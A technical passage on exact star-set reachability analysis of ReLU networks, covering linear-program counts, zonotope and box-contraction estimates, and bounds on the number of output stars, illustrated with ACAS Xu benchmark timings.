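The same cut also adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 to the (−, −, −) star. Every point of the (−, −) square already satisfies this constraint, but every later LP on the star must include the extra row.

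An empty star contains no points, so keeping it leaves the union of all the stars exact but takes extra computing time. The published pseudocode has no step that removes empty stars, so an empty star would go on to the next layer, where the range LPs have no solution. The NNV toolbox must remove them somewhere or avoid creating them, since Bak and colleagues ran both NNV and their own program on property 9 and network 3-3 and got 338,600 paths from each.

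A program that keeps the old ranges can test each star for emptiness after the cuts. This removes the (−, −, +) star in the example, but it may leave other useless pieces. The one-point piece in the example for Copy is not empty, so the test keeps it. Recomputing the range of x₃ would have prevented that cut.

### Recomputing the ranges on each piece

The program can avoid empty pieces by applying the sign test to the current piece just before each step. It then finds that neuron 3 is stable on the (−, −) square, so it never creates a star with the pattern (−, −, +).

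The simplest program of this kind computes both ends of the range for every neuron on every current piece. In the example it tests neuron 1 on one star, neuron 2 on two stars, neuron 3 on four stars and neuron 4 on seven stars. With two LPs per test, the total is

2 + 4 + 8 + 14 = 28.

Half of these LPs are for neuron 4, which is stable over the whole box, so the program confirms the same fact seven times. If neuron 4 came first, the total would be 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 LPs, and the output would be the same seven pieces. But the program starts without information about which neurons are stable.

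Bak and colleagues therefore combine early and repeated testing in a version called Eager. It computes the ranges of all neurons in the layer right after the affine map. After a split, it recomputes the ranges on both new pieces, but only for later neurons in the layer that were not already found stable. Stable neurons can be skipped because a neuron's range on a piece lies inside its range on the parent, so a stable neuron stays stable with the same sign. One early test can replace a very large number of tests on later pieces if the neuron is stable from the start, but it is wasted if the neuron is unstable, because Eager has to repeat it on both pieces.

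In the example, Eager solves eight LPs after the affine map, then eight for neurons 2 and 3 on the two halves of the box, and then eight for neuron 3 on the four squares, for a total of 24. The table compares the schemes.

| How the program finds the signs in the four-neuron example | LPs | Output stars |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends, once for the whole layer | 8 | 8, one of them empty |
| The same, followed by one emptiness test per star | 16 | 7 |
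| Both ends, for every neuron on every current piece | 28 | 7 |
| Both ends, for the whole layer first and again after splits (Eager) | 24 | 7 |
| One end, chosen with the stored point | 15 | 7 |

On this small example, reusing the old ranges and testing at the end takes fewer LPs than recomputing both ends everywhere. This changes when a layer has many unstable neurons, because the number of stars to test at the end can become enormous. Eager also gains little on small problems. In Bak and colleagues' experiments, it cut the time for property 3 and network 1-1 from 80 to 58 seconds, in a program that already used the stored point and fast zonotope estimates.

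### Counting the linear programs

Let k_j be the number of stars after the j-th neuron, counting neurons across all layers, with k₀ = 1 for the input star. Let N be the total number of neurons and K = k_N the number of final stars. Assume the program prunes exactly, meaning it splits a star only if the neuron's range over that star contains both negative and positive values.

Every star then has at least one non-empty successor. If x is a point of the star, the ReLU at neuron j maps x to some point, and this point lies in one of the pieces that the step produces. So no branch of the computation dies out, and the number of stars never falls:

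1 = k₀ ≤ k₁ ≤ … ≤ k_N = K.

The affine maps between layers do not change this, since they turn each star into exactly one star. Before neuron j there are k_{j−1} stars, and each needs two LPs, so the total number of range LPs is

2(k₀ + k₁ + … + k_{N−1}) ≤ 2NK.

In the example, there are 1, 2, 4 and 7 stars before the four neurons, respectively. These add up to 14, which gives the 28 LPs counted above. The upper bound is 2 · 4 · 7 = 56. The work is therefore proportional to the size of the output, apart from a factor that grows only with the size of the network. The bound does not limit K, which can grow exponentially.

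If the unsafe region is convex, the safety check needs up to K more LPs, one for each final star. Tran and colleagues count only these LPs. By their Theorem 1, the worst case takes 2^N feasibility problems, each with N + p + s constraints and m variables, where p is the number of constraints on the input, s is the number of constraints in the safety specification and m is the number of predicate variables. With exact pruning, the count is K instead of 2^N.

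With a stored point, each star needs only one LP per neuron, which halves the bound to NK, apart from the extra LPs for stored points with x_i = 0. Each split adds one star and no star disappears, so there are exactly K − 1 splits. The other LPs only confirm that a neuron is stable. In the example, six of the 15 LPs cause splits, eight confirm stability, and one is the extra LP for the starting point. For property 9 and network 3-3, with 300 neurons and 338,600 paths, there are 338,599 splits, while NK is about 102 million. Even if the actual number of LPs is only a small fraction of this bound, most of them confirm stability, and a faster estimate can often replace those.

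The number of LPs comes closer to the ceiling when the splits happen early. If most of them happen in the first layer, the program has to test every later neuron on nearly K stars, whereas if they happen late, most tests take place while there are still few stars.

Rada and Černý analyse the same count for hyperplanes, and the ReLU step within one layer is the problem they study. Neuron i defines the hyperplane V_i α = −c_i in the space of the predicate variables, and the pieces are the cells that these hyperplanes cut out of the predicate's polytope. In the next layer, each piece has its own basis matrix and therefore its own hyperplanes, so a network gives a nested series of these problems. The argument that there are no dead branches applies to each of them.

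Their formula for the number of LPs starts with m|C|, where m is the number of hyperplanes and |C| the number of cells, and subtracts for each cell the position of the hyperplane at which the algorithm found it. In the four-neuron example, one new piece appears at neuron 1, two at neuron 2 and three at neuron 3. The formula gives 4 · 7 − (1 + 2 · 2 + 3 · 3) = 14, the same as the sum of the star counts.

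In their experiments, 25 random hyperplanes in five dimensions produced 68,406 cells and took 245,506 LPs, or 3.6 per cell, far below the upper bound of 25. But they also constructed sets of hyperplanes for which the average approaches half the bound as the number of hyperplanes grows. For 40 such lines in the plane, the algorithm solved 1,562 LPs for 80 cells, or 19.5 per cell, compared with a bound of 40.

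Without pruning there is no bound of this kind. If a layer has u unstable neurons and the program reuses the old ranges, it turns each incoming star into 2^u stars, or 1,048,576 for u = 20, and most of them may be empty. For 20 random hyperplanes in five dimensions, Rada and Černý found 21,700 cells, the largest number possible, and their algorithm needed 60,460 LPs to list them. A program that makes all the cuts before testing for emptiness would need more than a million LPs for the same result. If it instead tests both halves after every cut, it never holds empty stars from more than one cut at a time and does almost the same work as Copy.

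### How large the linear programs become

Each split adds one constraint to a star and no predicate variables, as the previous section showed. Only the splits on a star's own path count, so an ACAS Xu star that starts with 10 constraints has 50 after 40 such splits. The LPs near the input are the smallest, and there are fewer of them.

Many of these constraints eventually become redundant. The (+, +, +) piece of the example has seven constraints, but its region has only five sides, because α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0 make the lower sides of the box redundant. A program could remove such rows to keep the LPs small, but it has to solve more LPs to find them.

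Rada and Černý tested this trade-off. On 25 random hyperplanes in six dimensions, the basic version of their algorithm, which keeps every constraint, solved 726,206 LPs in 268 seconds, or about 0.4 milliseconds per LP. A version that uses only the hyperplanes bordering the current cell solved 3.4 million smaller LPs in 2,317 seconds, or about 0.7 milliseconds per LP. They attribute much of this difference to their solver, Gurobi, a commercial program that reuses information from the previous LP. When consecutive LPs differ in only one constraint, Gurobi can solve the next one quickly, but a program that selects the bordering hyperplanes often has to rebuild the LP from scratch. When they prevented Gurobi from reusing anything, the version with smaller LPs was faster than the basic version for large numbers of hyperplanes.

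### Warm starts

Reusing the previous solution in this way is called a warm start. Bak and Duggirala explain how it works for the simplex method, an LP algorithm that first finds a corner of the region satisfying all constraints and then moves along the edges until it reaches the best corner. A warm start gives the algorithm a corner to begin with, specified by the constraints that hold with equality there. If that corner satisfies the other constraints too, the algorithm skips the search for a first corner, and if it is also close to the best one, the remaining path is short.

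Stars suit warm starts because an affine map leaves the predicate unchanged. Bak and Duggirala used warm starts in Hylaa, their program for linear control systems, where the star's predicate stays the same from one time step to the next. On a 349-dimensional model of a beam, adding warm starts to their other main optimisation reduced the time from 12 minutes to about 1.4 minutes.

The same reasoning applies in part to a ReLU network. Between two neurons on the same piece, only the function to minimise or maximise changes, so the last optimal corner still satisfies the constraints. This also holds when the piece passes into the next layer. In a control system with small time steps, consecutive LPs also have nearly the same objective, so the best corner often stays the same. But in a ReLU network, the weight rows of two neighbouring neurons can point in completely different directions, so a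 warm start avoids the search for a first corner but may still need many steps to reach the best one.

A split adds a constraint, which can exclude the last corner from one of the two pieces. The next LP on that piece can then start from the stored point if that point is a corner. A stored point from an LP solved by the simplex method was a corner of the star at that time, and it remains a corner when we add constraints that it satisfies. The original centre of the input box is the only stored point that is not a corner.

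The solvers behind the two main programs support warm starts to different degrees. Bak's *nnenum*, the documentation of the program from the 2020 paper, names GLPK, a free LP library, as its solver. PyGLPK's *Object Documentation* describes a Python interface to GLPK that lets a user set the initial basis before the simplex method starts. (Here "basis" means the choice of constraints that determines the starting corner, not the basis matrix of a star.) NNV's *LP Solvers & Configuration* lists three solvers, all called through the function lpsolver(): MATLAB's built-in linprog, which it rates slowest, GLPK, and Gurobi, which it rates fastest. When a program changes an LP and solves it again, Gurobi starts from the previous solution by default. An example in Gurobi's *Lpmod Examples* sets one variable's upper bound to zero, then compares the number of iterations and the time needed to solve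 the changed LP from the old solution and from scratch.

To use warm starts, a program needs a solver that supports them, and it also has to keep the LP in memory from one neuron to the next, changing only the objective or adding a row. If it passes new matrices to the solver for every neuron, the solver starts each LP from scratch. Bak and colleagues timed ten versions of their program, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of warm starts, so their results do not show how much time warm starts can save on ACAS Xu. They note that some competing tools used Gurobi, which is probably faster than their solver, GLPK, so differences in run time between tools partly reflect the choice of solver.

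## Cheap estimates that avoid linear programs

Many of the LPs in the exact method only confirm that a neuron is stable. In the four-neuron example, testing both ends of every range takes 28 LPs, and 16 of them lead to no split. A rougher calculation can often give the same answer, as long as it never makes a range too narrow. Bak and colleagues take such estimates from an outer zonotope that the program stores with each star.

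### A box in place of the predicate

The outer zonotope has the same centre c and basis matrix V as its star, but a box replaces the predicate:

{ c + Vα : l_j ≤ α_j ≤ u_j for every j }.

The box must contain every α that satisfies Cα ≤ d. The zonotope then contains the star, because both sets use the same map c + Vα. If the input set is a box, its sides give l and u, and the zonotope and the star start out equal. For any other input polytope, the program solves 2m LPs once at the start to find the minimum and maximum of each of the m predicate variables.

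Neuron i has the pre-activation value c_i + Σ_j V_ij α_j. Inside the box, each term V_ij α_j again takes its extremes separately, at l_j or u_j depending on the sign of V_ij. The smallest and largest pre-activation values over the zonotope are therefore

c_i + Σ_j min(V_ij l_j, V_ij u_j) and c_i + Σ_j max(V_ij l_j, V_ij u_j).

With l_j = −1 and u_j = 1 these are the ends c_i ± Σ_j |V_ij| from the first section. (Bak and colleagues state the same result for an arbitrary direction. Their printed equations 2 and 5 have v_i, an entry of the direction vector, where the generator g_i, a column of the basis matrix, belongs.)

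For neuron 4 of the example, x₄ = 2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂. When α₁ and α₂ each range from −1 to 1, each of the two α terms lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the estimated range of x₄ is 1 to 3.

Estimating a whole layer of 50 neurons with five predicate variables takes only about 500 multiplications if the program uses the midpoint and half-width of each side of the box. That count does not depend on the number of constraints in the predicate, whereas every split on a star's path adds a row to its LPs.

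Applying the affine map or zeroing a row changes only c and V, so one update serves both the star and the zonotope. Bak and colleagues point out that the program can store a single copy of c and V. The outer zonotope adds 2m numbers to each star, or ten for an ACAS Xu network.

Splitting is the only step whose result a zonotope cannot represent exactly. The simplest approach is to add the new constraint to the predicate and leave l and u unchanged. Each piece is a subset of the old star, so the old zonotope still contains it.

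### What an estimate can settle

If the lower end of the estimate is at least 0, then x_i ≥ 0 throughout the zonotope. The zonotope contains the star, so the neuron is stable and positive over the star. Similarly, if the upper end is at most 0, the neuron is stable and negative. In both cases an LP would have given the same sign, so the program produces the same pieces and the method stays exact even though the estimate is approximate.

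An estimate that contains zero does not prove that the neuron's input takes both signs, because the corner of the box where an end occurs may violate the predicate. Suppose the box still runs from −1 to 1 in both directions for the square in the example where α₁ and α₂ are both at most 0. The estimate for neuron 3 is then −2.5 to 1.5, but the value 1.5 occurs at (1, 1), which is outside the square, and the true upper end is −0.5. A program that relied on the estimate would split here and create the empty star (−, −, +). Bak and colleagues therefore return to the LP test whenever the estimate contains both signs, and compute either both ends or only the one that the stored point selects.

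With the box fixed, the LP count in the example drops from 28 to 14, because the estimate settles neuron 4 on all seven pieces without any LPs. The remaining 14 LPs are for neurons 1, 2 and 3.

### Shrinking the box after a split

A fixed box gets looser with every split. After dozens of splits, a star in the last layers may represent only a small part of the input set, while its zonotope still covers the whole set. Most of the zonotope's estimated ranges then contain zero, so the program solves nearly as many LPs as it would without a zonotope. Bak and colleagues saw this on their hardest test cases. Their remedy is contraction, which moves l and u inwards after a split as far as possible while keeping every permitted α in the box.

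The most accurate way to update the predicate bounds is to solve LPs that minimize and maximize each predicate variable α_j subject to Cα ≤ d, and take the results as the new l_j and u_j. This gives the smallest box that contains the predicate's polytope. Each new piece takes 2m LPs, so ACAS Xu needs 10 per piece and 20 per split.

The cheap version looks only at the old box and the constraint that the split has just added. Write this constraint as f·α ≤ g. On the positive piece f = −V_i and g = c_i, and on the negative piece f = V_i and g = −c_i. The algorithm in the appendix of Bak and colleagues comes down to these steps:

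1. Find the corner v of the box where f·α is smallest. Its entry v_j is l_j if f_j ≥ 0 and u_j if f_j < 0.
2. Compute the slack s = g − f·v. If s is negative, even the best corner violates the constraint, so the piece is empty.
3. For each j with f_j > 0, lower u_j to l_j + s/f_j if that is smaller than the current u_j.
4. For each j with f_j < 0, raise l_j to u_j + s/f_j if that is larger than the current l_j. (Here s/f_j is zero or negative.)
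5. If f_j = 0, leave both ends as they are.

These steps lose no permitted point. For any α in the box with f·α ≤ g, each other term f_k α_k is at least f_k v_k, so f_j α_j is at most f_j v_j + s. Dividing by f_j gives the new end in step 3 or step 4. This bound is the best possible for this one constraint, because the point with α_j at the new end and its other coordinates taken from v lies in the box and on the cut. The steps move only the ends that v does not use, so s stays the same and one pass over the variables is enough.

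In the example, the split at neuron 1 gives the negative piece the constraint α₁ ≤ 0. The corner is (−1, −1), the slack is 1, and u₁ drops from 1 to 0. The split at neuron 2 lowers u₂ in the same way. On the (−, −) square, the estimate for neuron 3 narrows from [−2.5, 1.5] to [−2.5, −0.5], so the neuron is negative there and needs no LP. The LP count drops from 14 to 12, and all 12 belong to tests that end in a split. If the program also keeps a stored point, the count drops from 15 to 8 with a fixed box and to 7 with contraction.

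Angled cuts also shrink the box. When neuron 3 splits the (+, +) square, its negative piece gets the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. At the corner (0, 0), the slack is 0.5, so both upper ends fall from 1 to 0.5. The permitted α form a triangle that fills half of the new box and 1/32 of the original box.

On all seven final pieces of the example, the version without LPs finds the same box as the LPs, but it can give a looser box when several constraints together imply a tighter bound. This happens if the program processes the neurons in the order 3, 1, 2. The positive side of neuron 3 has α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5, and contraction gives the box from −0.5 to 1 in both variables. The negative side of neuron 1 then adds α₁ ≤ 0. This constraint does not involve α₂, so the version without LPs leaves α₂ between −0.5 and 1, and the program needs an LP for neuron 2. Contraction by LPs would find that the two constraints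 together imply α₂ ≥ 0.5.

Here a second pass with the older constraint would have found it as well, but repeated passes do not always find the tightest bounds. On the box where α₁ and α₂ both range from −1 to 1, neither α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0.5 nor α₂ + α₁ ≤ 0.5 tightens the box by itself, no matter how many times each is applied. Adding the two constraints gives α₂ ≤ 0.5, but finding this bound requires using both at once, as an LP does.

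In the four-neuron layer, the program would solve 48 LPs to gain this extra accuracy and avoid two, because six splits create 12 new pieces and contracting each piece's box takes four LPs.

### Estimating the whole layer first

The Eager version from the previous section can also use the outer zonotope. In that case, it first estimates the range of every neuron in the layer and solves LPs only for neurons whose estimated range contains both negative and positive values. After a split, it contracts the boxes of the two pieces before recomputing the remaining ranges.

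Testing a neuron early takes fewer than twice as many tests as waiting until the pieces reach it. If L pieces reach neuron n, a program that waits tests the neuron L times. A program that tests early does so on the star that leaves the affine map and on both stars from each of the L − 1 splits, so at most 2L − 1 times.

The zonotope reduces the advantage of early testing because it identifies many stable neurons on every piece with very little computation. Early ranges still help with stable neurons whose estimates contain zero. The four-neuron layer has no such neurons over the full box, and with contraction the early program solves 20 LPs on it, compared with 12 for the late one. Early testing also adds some overhead, because the program has to store the ranges with each star and copy them at every split.

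### What each step saves on ACAS Xu

Bak and colleagues timed these steps on the 180 cases, with the same limit of ten minutes per case. Each column of the table up to the early ranges adds a step to the previous column. The two forms of contraction are alternatives, each added to the early ranges. Times are in seconds.

| Case | Stored point | Zonotope added | Early ranges | Contraction by LPs | Simple contraction |
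|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 1-1 | 166 | 159 | 129 | 65 | 50 |
| Property 2, network 1-1 | 159 | 165 | 128 | 67 | 46 |
| Property 3, network 1-1 | 116 | 80 | 58 | 103 | 58 |
| Property 4, network 1-1 | 34 | 22 | 16 | 23 | 16 |
| Cases finished, out of 180 | 147 | 147 | 152 | 157 | 166 |

On property 2, adding the zonotope slows the program slightly, from 159 to 165 seconds, apparently because the fixed box settles too few signs to make up for the time spent computing it. On property 3, adding it saves 36 seconds. Contraction, by contrast, helps on property 2, where LPs cut the time from 128 to 67 seconds and the simple version cuts it to 46. On property 3, the LPs raise the time from 58 to 103 seconds and the simple version changes nothing.

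The full results follow this pattern closely. Contraction by LPs sped up every case of properties 1 and 2 that finished with early ranges and took more than about a second, but it did not speed up any case of properties 3 and 4. The simple version was at least as fast as the LP version in every case, to the precision of the printed times.

The input sets probably explain most of this. Property 3 restricts the intruder's position and heading to narrow ranges. In the definitions of Katz and colleagues, properties 1 and 2 share one input set, which leaves the angle to the intruder and the intruder's heading free. Over a small input box, many neurons are stable from the start, and the first estimate is enough to identify them. Over a large box, many neurons become stable only after several splits. They can't be identified from a box that never shrinks, so contraction can remove far more LPs.

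The timings alone don't show how many LPs each step removed. In *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) counted the LPs for seven cases from properties 3 and 4, three of which are in the table. The column for unstable neurons counts the tests that no estimate can avoid, because these neurons take both signs.

| Case | LPs for ranges, no estimate | Fixed box | Contracted box | Unstable neurons | LPs spent on contraction |
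|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, network 1-6 | 91,762 | 11,152 | 3,382 | 1,886 | 12,765 |
| Property 3, network 5-2 | 54,758 | 15,523 | 7,762 | 3,779 | 21,249 |
| Property 4, network 2-7 | 38,748 | 3,851 | 1,249 | 753 | 5,533 |

Even with a fixed box, the zonotope removes between 72% and 90% of the range LPs in the seven cases. Contraction removes most of the remaining range LPs that an estimate could remove, but in every case it requires solving 1.6 to 2.7 times as many LPs as it avoids. On property 3 and network 1-6, for example, it avoids 7,770 range LPs but requires solving 12,765 others.

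This form of contraction already avoided some LPs. For each side of the box, the program keeps a point of the star that touches that side, and after a split it solves a new LP only if the new constraint excludes the point. The 2020 program would solve more LPs, since its paper describes it as solving all 2m. Network 5-2 has the worst ratio of the seven, and in the 2020 timings contraction by LPs raised its time on property 3 from 2 seconds to 4. The two papers used different versions of the program, so this match is only suggestive evidence for the obvious explanation of the 103 seconds on network 1-1. There are no such counts for property 2, but the halved time there implies that contraction saved more work than its LPs took.

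Five predicate variables is a small number, and Bak and colleagues expect both forms of contraction to take longer when the input has more dimensions. The LP version slows down more, because each extra dimension adds two LPs per piece.

### Tighter shapes than a box

Bak, Dohmen and colleagues wanted an estimate between the box and the full predicate. A hexatope also allows constraints on the difference of two predicate variables, such as α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.3, and an octatope allows constraints on their sums as well. Both can describe some slanted cuts that a box cannot. On property 3 and network 1-6, the number of range LPs fell from 3,382 with the contracted box to 2,635 with the hexatope and 2,571 with the octatope.

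The extra computation was again in contraction. The number of possible constraints grows with the square of the number of variables, and the number of LPs used to tighten them rose from 12,765 to 38,400 for the hexatope and 115,200 for the octatope.

Finding the extremes over an octatope also takes more than a sum. In theory it is easier than general linear programming, because the problem reduces to sending a flow through a network at minimum cost, which has its own special algorithms. When Bak, Dohmen and colleagues tested this, however, a Python library's flow algorithm took about 1.9 milliseconds per problem and failed on 0.65% of them for numerical reasons. The general solver Gurobi took 0.17 milliseconds on the same constraints and never failed. Octatopes therefore give better estimates but do not yet make the program faster, and Bak, Dohmen and colleagues say that both contraction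 and the flow solvers must improve first.

### The zonotope in NNV

*Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the original 2019 work on the star method, also attaches an outer zonotope to every star. The method uses the zonotope to decide whether a neuron needs a split, a step called a zonotope pre-filter. Tran, Pal and colleagues report that the pre-filter greatly reduces the number of LPs and that their method runs 20 to 1,400 times as fast as Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues.

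That second figure doesn't measure the zonotope's contribution, because Tran and colleagues had already reported a speed-up of 19 times over Reluplex in 2019, on several processor cores and without the pre-filter. Franz Link also notes in a 2025 bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen that the gain over Reluplex appears with or without the zonotope. The step-by-step timings above are better evidence, because only one thing changes between neighbouring columns.

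NNV still relies on this idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verification tools, NNV starts with a loose approximation, moves to a tighter one based on zonotope pre-filtering, and uses the exact method last, when possible.

### Linear bounds

According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Bak's program nnenum added another kind of estimate in 2023. It now also propagates one lower and one upper bound for each neuron, similar to the established methods DeepPoly and CROWN. Each bound is a linear function that stays below or above the neuron's value over the whole set.

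Linear bounds give no tighter estimate than the zonotope for the layer that the program is currently splitting. On any one star, the pre-activation value is exactly c_i + V_i α, so the best lower and upper bounds are the same function, and the estimate depends only on the box. Linear bounds are useful in later layers, after neurons that the program has not yet split.

For an unstable neuron whose input x ranges from a to b, the program can bound the output with two of the lines from the approximate star method, 0 below and b(x − a)/(b − a) above. The line x is the other possible lower bound. Substituting c_i + V_i α for x makes the bounds linear functions of α. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such outputs. To find its lower bound, the program uses the lower function for positive weights and the upper function for negative weights. It then collects the coefficients of each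 α_j and finds the smallest value over the box with the same sum as before.

Add to the four-neuron example a neuron in the next layer with the pre-activation value t = y₄ − y₁ − 0.5. Neuron 4 is stable, so y₄ = 2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ exactly. Neuron 1 ranges from −1 to 1, which gives y₁ ≤ 0.5α₁ + 0.5. Therefore

t ≥ 2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ − (0.5α₁ + 0.5) − 0.5 = 1 − 0.5α₂ ≥ 0.5.

The new neuron is positive over the entire box before any split, so it is positive on all seven pieces. Bounding y₄ and y₁ separately gives only t ≥ 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which does not determine the neuron's sign. The linear bounds determine it because the α₁ terms cancel.

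A zonotope can also handle an unstable neuron without a split by enclosing the output in a band between two parallel lines and adding a variable for the position within the band. For neuron 1, the band runs from 0.5α₁ to 0.5α₁ + 0.5. It gives the same lower bound for t and an exact upper bound of 2, while the linear bounds with the lower line 0 give an upper bound of 2.5. For y₁ itself, the band allows values down to −0.5, while the linear bounds stop at 0. Neither estimate is always tighter, so it is worth keeping both, as nnenum does.

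Linear bounds can also show which neurons need splitting, without an outer zonotope. NeVer2, a verification tool that represents its sets as stars, uses linear bounds to sort neurons into stable and unstable, according to its entry in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It then refines its approximation by branching on the unstable neurons. One of its rules for choosing the next neuron favours those in early layers, and another uses the bounds again, choosing by the area between the lower and upper lines.

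## How many stars come out

The estimates in the previous section reduce the number of LPs but not the number of stars. In the bound of 2NK range LPs, we know the number of neurons N in advance, but not the number of final stars K. On the ACAS Xu networks alone, K varies from a few hundred to hundreds of millions.

### What the count includes

The method produces one star for each activation pattern that occurs on a part of the input set with an interior, and it does not merge stars even if their outputs coincide. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small network that illustrates this. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. The first layer has pre-activation values z₁, z₂ and −z₂, and outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. The second has pre-activation values −y₁ + y₂ − y₃, y₂ and y₃. The network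 then adds the first and third outputs of the second layer and subtracts the second, which gives max(−z₂, min(0, −z₁)).

When both inputs vary between −1 and 1, the first layer cuts the input square into its four quadrants. The second layer cuts only the quadrant where both inputs are positive, along the line z₁ = z₂, so the method returns five stars. Two of them cover the outputs from −1 to 0, two cover the outputs from 0 to 1, and one contains only the output 0. Their union, the reachable set, is a single interval from −1 to 1.

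Stargalla and colleagues compare six definitions of a "linear region" from the literature, which do not all give the same count on this network. They count seven activation patterns, five with an interior and two that occur only on half-lines where z₂ = 0. Four convex regions are enough to describe the function, which uses only three linear formulas (0, −z₁ and −z₂). The number of activation patterns is never smaller than any of the other counts. K is the number of patterns with an interior, restricted to the input set.

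A network with many linear regions therefore also has many activation patterns. The converse can fail, for instance when a whole layer outputs zero on several neighbouring pieces, so that they share one formula. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that for all but exceptional weights most activation regions have their own formulas, so the two counts are usually close.

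### Upper bounds

Each neuron splits a star into at most two stars, so N neurons produce at most 2^N stars. This is Lemma 1 in the 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its bound is 2^300, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ stars.

This bound ignores the dimension of the input set. Let D be that dimension, which is five for an ACAS Xu box in which all five inputs vary. Within one layer, each unstable neuron cuts the region of permitted α along a hyperplane. Let r(n, D) be the largest number of pieces that n hyperplanes can make of a convex set with D dimensions. The last hyperplane adds one piece for every existing piece it passes through. The other n − 1 hyperplanes divide the last one, which has D − 1 dimensions, into at most r(n − 1, D − 1) parts, and each part lies in a different existing piece. Therefore

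r(n, D) ≤ r(n − 1, D) + r(n − 1, D − 1),

with r(0, D) = 1 and r(n, 0) = 1. The solution is

r(n, D) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, D) = Σ_{j=0..D} C(n, j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Three cuts in the plane give at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, and the four-neuron example, with its three unstable neurons, reaches this maximum. Rada and Černý use the same formula for the cells of a hyperplane arrangement.

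In the next layer, the same bound applies to each piece separately, so the bounds for the layers multiply. For a layer of 50 neurons and five inputs,

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

Six such layers give at most 2,369,936⁶ stars, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. This is about 52 orders of magnitude below 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to compute.

The product can be tightened because zeroing neurons can remove dimensions. On the (−, −, −) piece of the four-neuron example, the outputs fill only a line segment. A next layer of 50 neurons can cut a segment into at most 51 parts, compared with 1,276 for a region of the plane. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) uses the dimension of the space corresponding to each region to obtain tighter upper and lower bounds, which are exact for networks with one input. The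 effect is small for ACAS Xu because, unless the weights are special, a layer loses a dimension only on pieces where fewer than five of its 50 neurons are positive.

Nor can any cleverer argument bring the bound for this shape of network down to a practical size. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that some network with D inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, all at least D, has at least

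⌊n₁/D⌋^D · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/D⌋^D · Σ_{j=0..D} C(n_L, j)

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the dimensions of ACAS Xu, each of the first five layers contributes 10⁵ and the sixth contributes 2,369,936, for a total of about 2.4 × 10³¹. These regions may extend over the whole input space, but Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying all biases by the same positive number rescales the picture without changing the number of regions. Some network of this shape therefore has at least 2.4 × 10³¹ activation patterns on a box of any size around the origin.

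### Measured counts

The trained ACAS Xu networks produce far fewer stars than this. The table lists known counts. For the three cases with a note, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues counted the splits, and the table adds one because a complete run has exactly one more star than splits. The last column gives log₂ K, the number of neurons that would produce K stars if each split every star.

| Input set and network | Stars | log₂ K |
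|---|---|---|
| Property 4, network 2-8 | 421 | 8.7 |
| Property 4, network 2-7 | 754 (from splits) | 9.6 |
| Property 3, network 1-6 | 1,887 (from splits) | 10.9 |
| Property 3, network 5-2 | 3,780 (from splits) | 11.9 |
| Property 9, network 3-3 | 338,600 | 18.4 |
| Property 2, network 4-2 | 484,555 | 18.9 |
| Property 7, network 1-9 | hundreds of millions | over 27 |

The first count comes from Tran and colleagues and the last three from Bak and colleagues. For property 7, which covers the entire input space, the program explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation and stopped, so the full count is larger but unknown.

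Except for property 7, every count in the table is below 2,369,936, the bound for the first layer alone. The largest of these counts, 484,555, is about a fifth of that bound. Most of the growth that the product bound allows in the five later layers does not occur.

### Why the counts stay low

For a single layer there is an exact formula. If the cuts are in general position (no two parallel, and no more of them through one point than necessary), the argument behind the recursion shows that the number of pieces is

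The number of stars that come out is 1, plus the number of cuts that cross the set, plus the number of pairs of cuts that meet inside it, plus the number of triples that do, and so on up to D cuts at a time.

A neuron adds no pieces if its cut misses the set, and two cuts that meet outside the set add two pieces instead of three. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons divides a square into 91 pieces, although 20 lines can make up to 211. If all 20 lines pass through the square, only 70 of their 190 possible crossings lie inside it.

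The same work includes a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Its first layer makes 20 pieces out of a possible 56. The second layer could cut each piece into as many as 16, but the final count is 41, about two per piece, because many of the layer's cuts miss a given piece altogether. The main weakness of the product bound is that it assumes the next layer's cuts cross every piece in every possible way, however small the piece is.

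The number of stars becomes very high only if the same neuron changes sign many times. This happens in a network with one input z between 0 and 1 and two neurons in every hidden layer, with pre-activation values t and t − 0.5. In the first layer t = z, and in each later layer t = 2y₁ − 4y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the previous layer's outputs. As the old t goes from 0 to 1, the new t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The first neuron of each layer is stable, and the second splits every star at t = 0.5. The first layer cuts at z = 0.5, the second at 0.25 and 0.75, and the third at the odd eighths. Ten layers give 1,024 stars from 20 neurons, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with one input gives at most 21.

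This construction depends on exact weights. If the weights are halved, so that t = y₁ − 2y₂, then t never exceeds 0.5 in the later layers. The second neurons in those layers are then stable, and the network produces two stars however deep it is.

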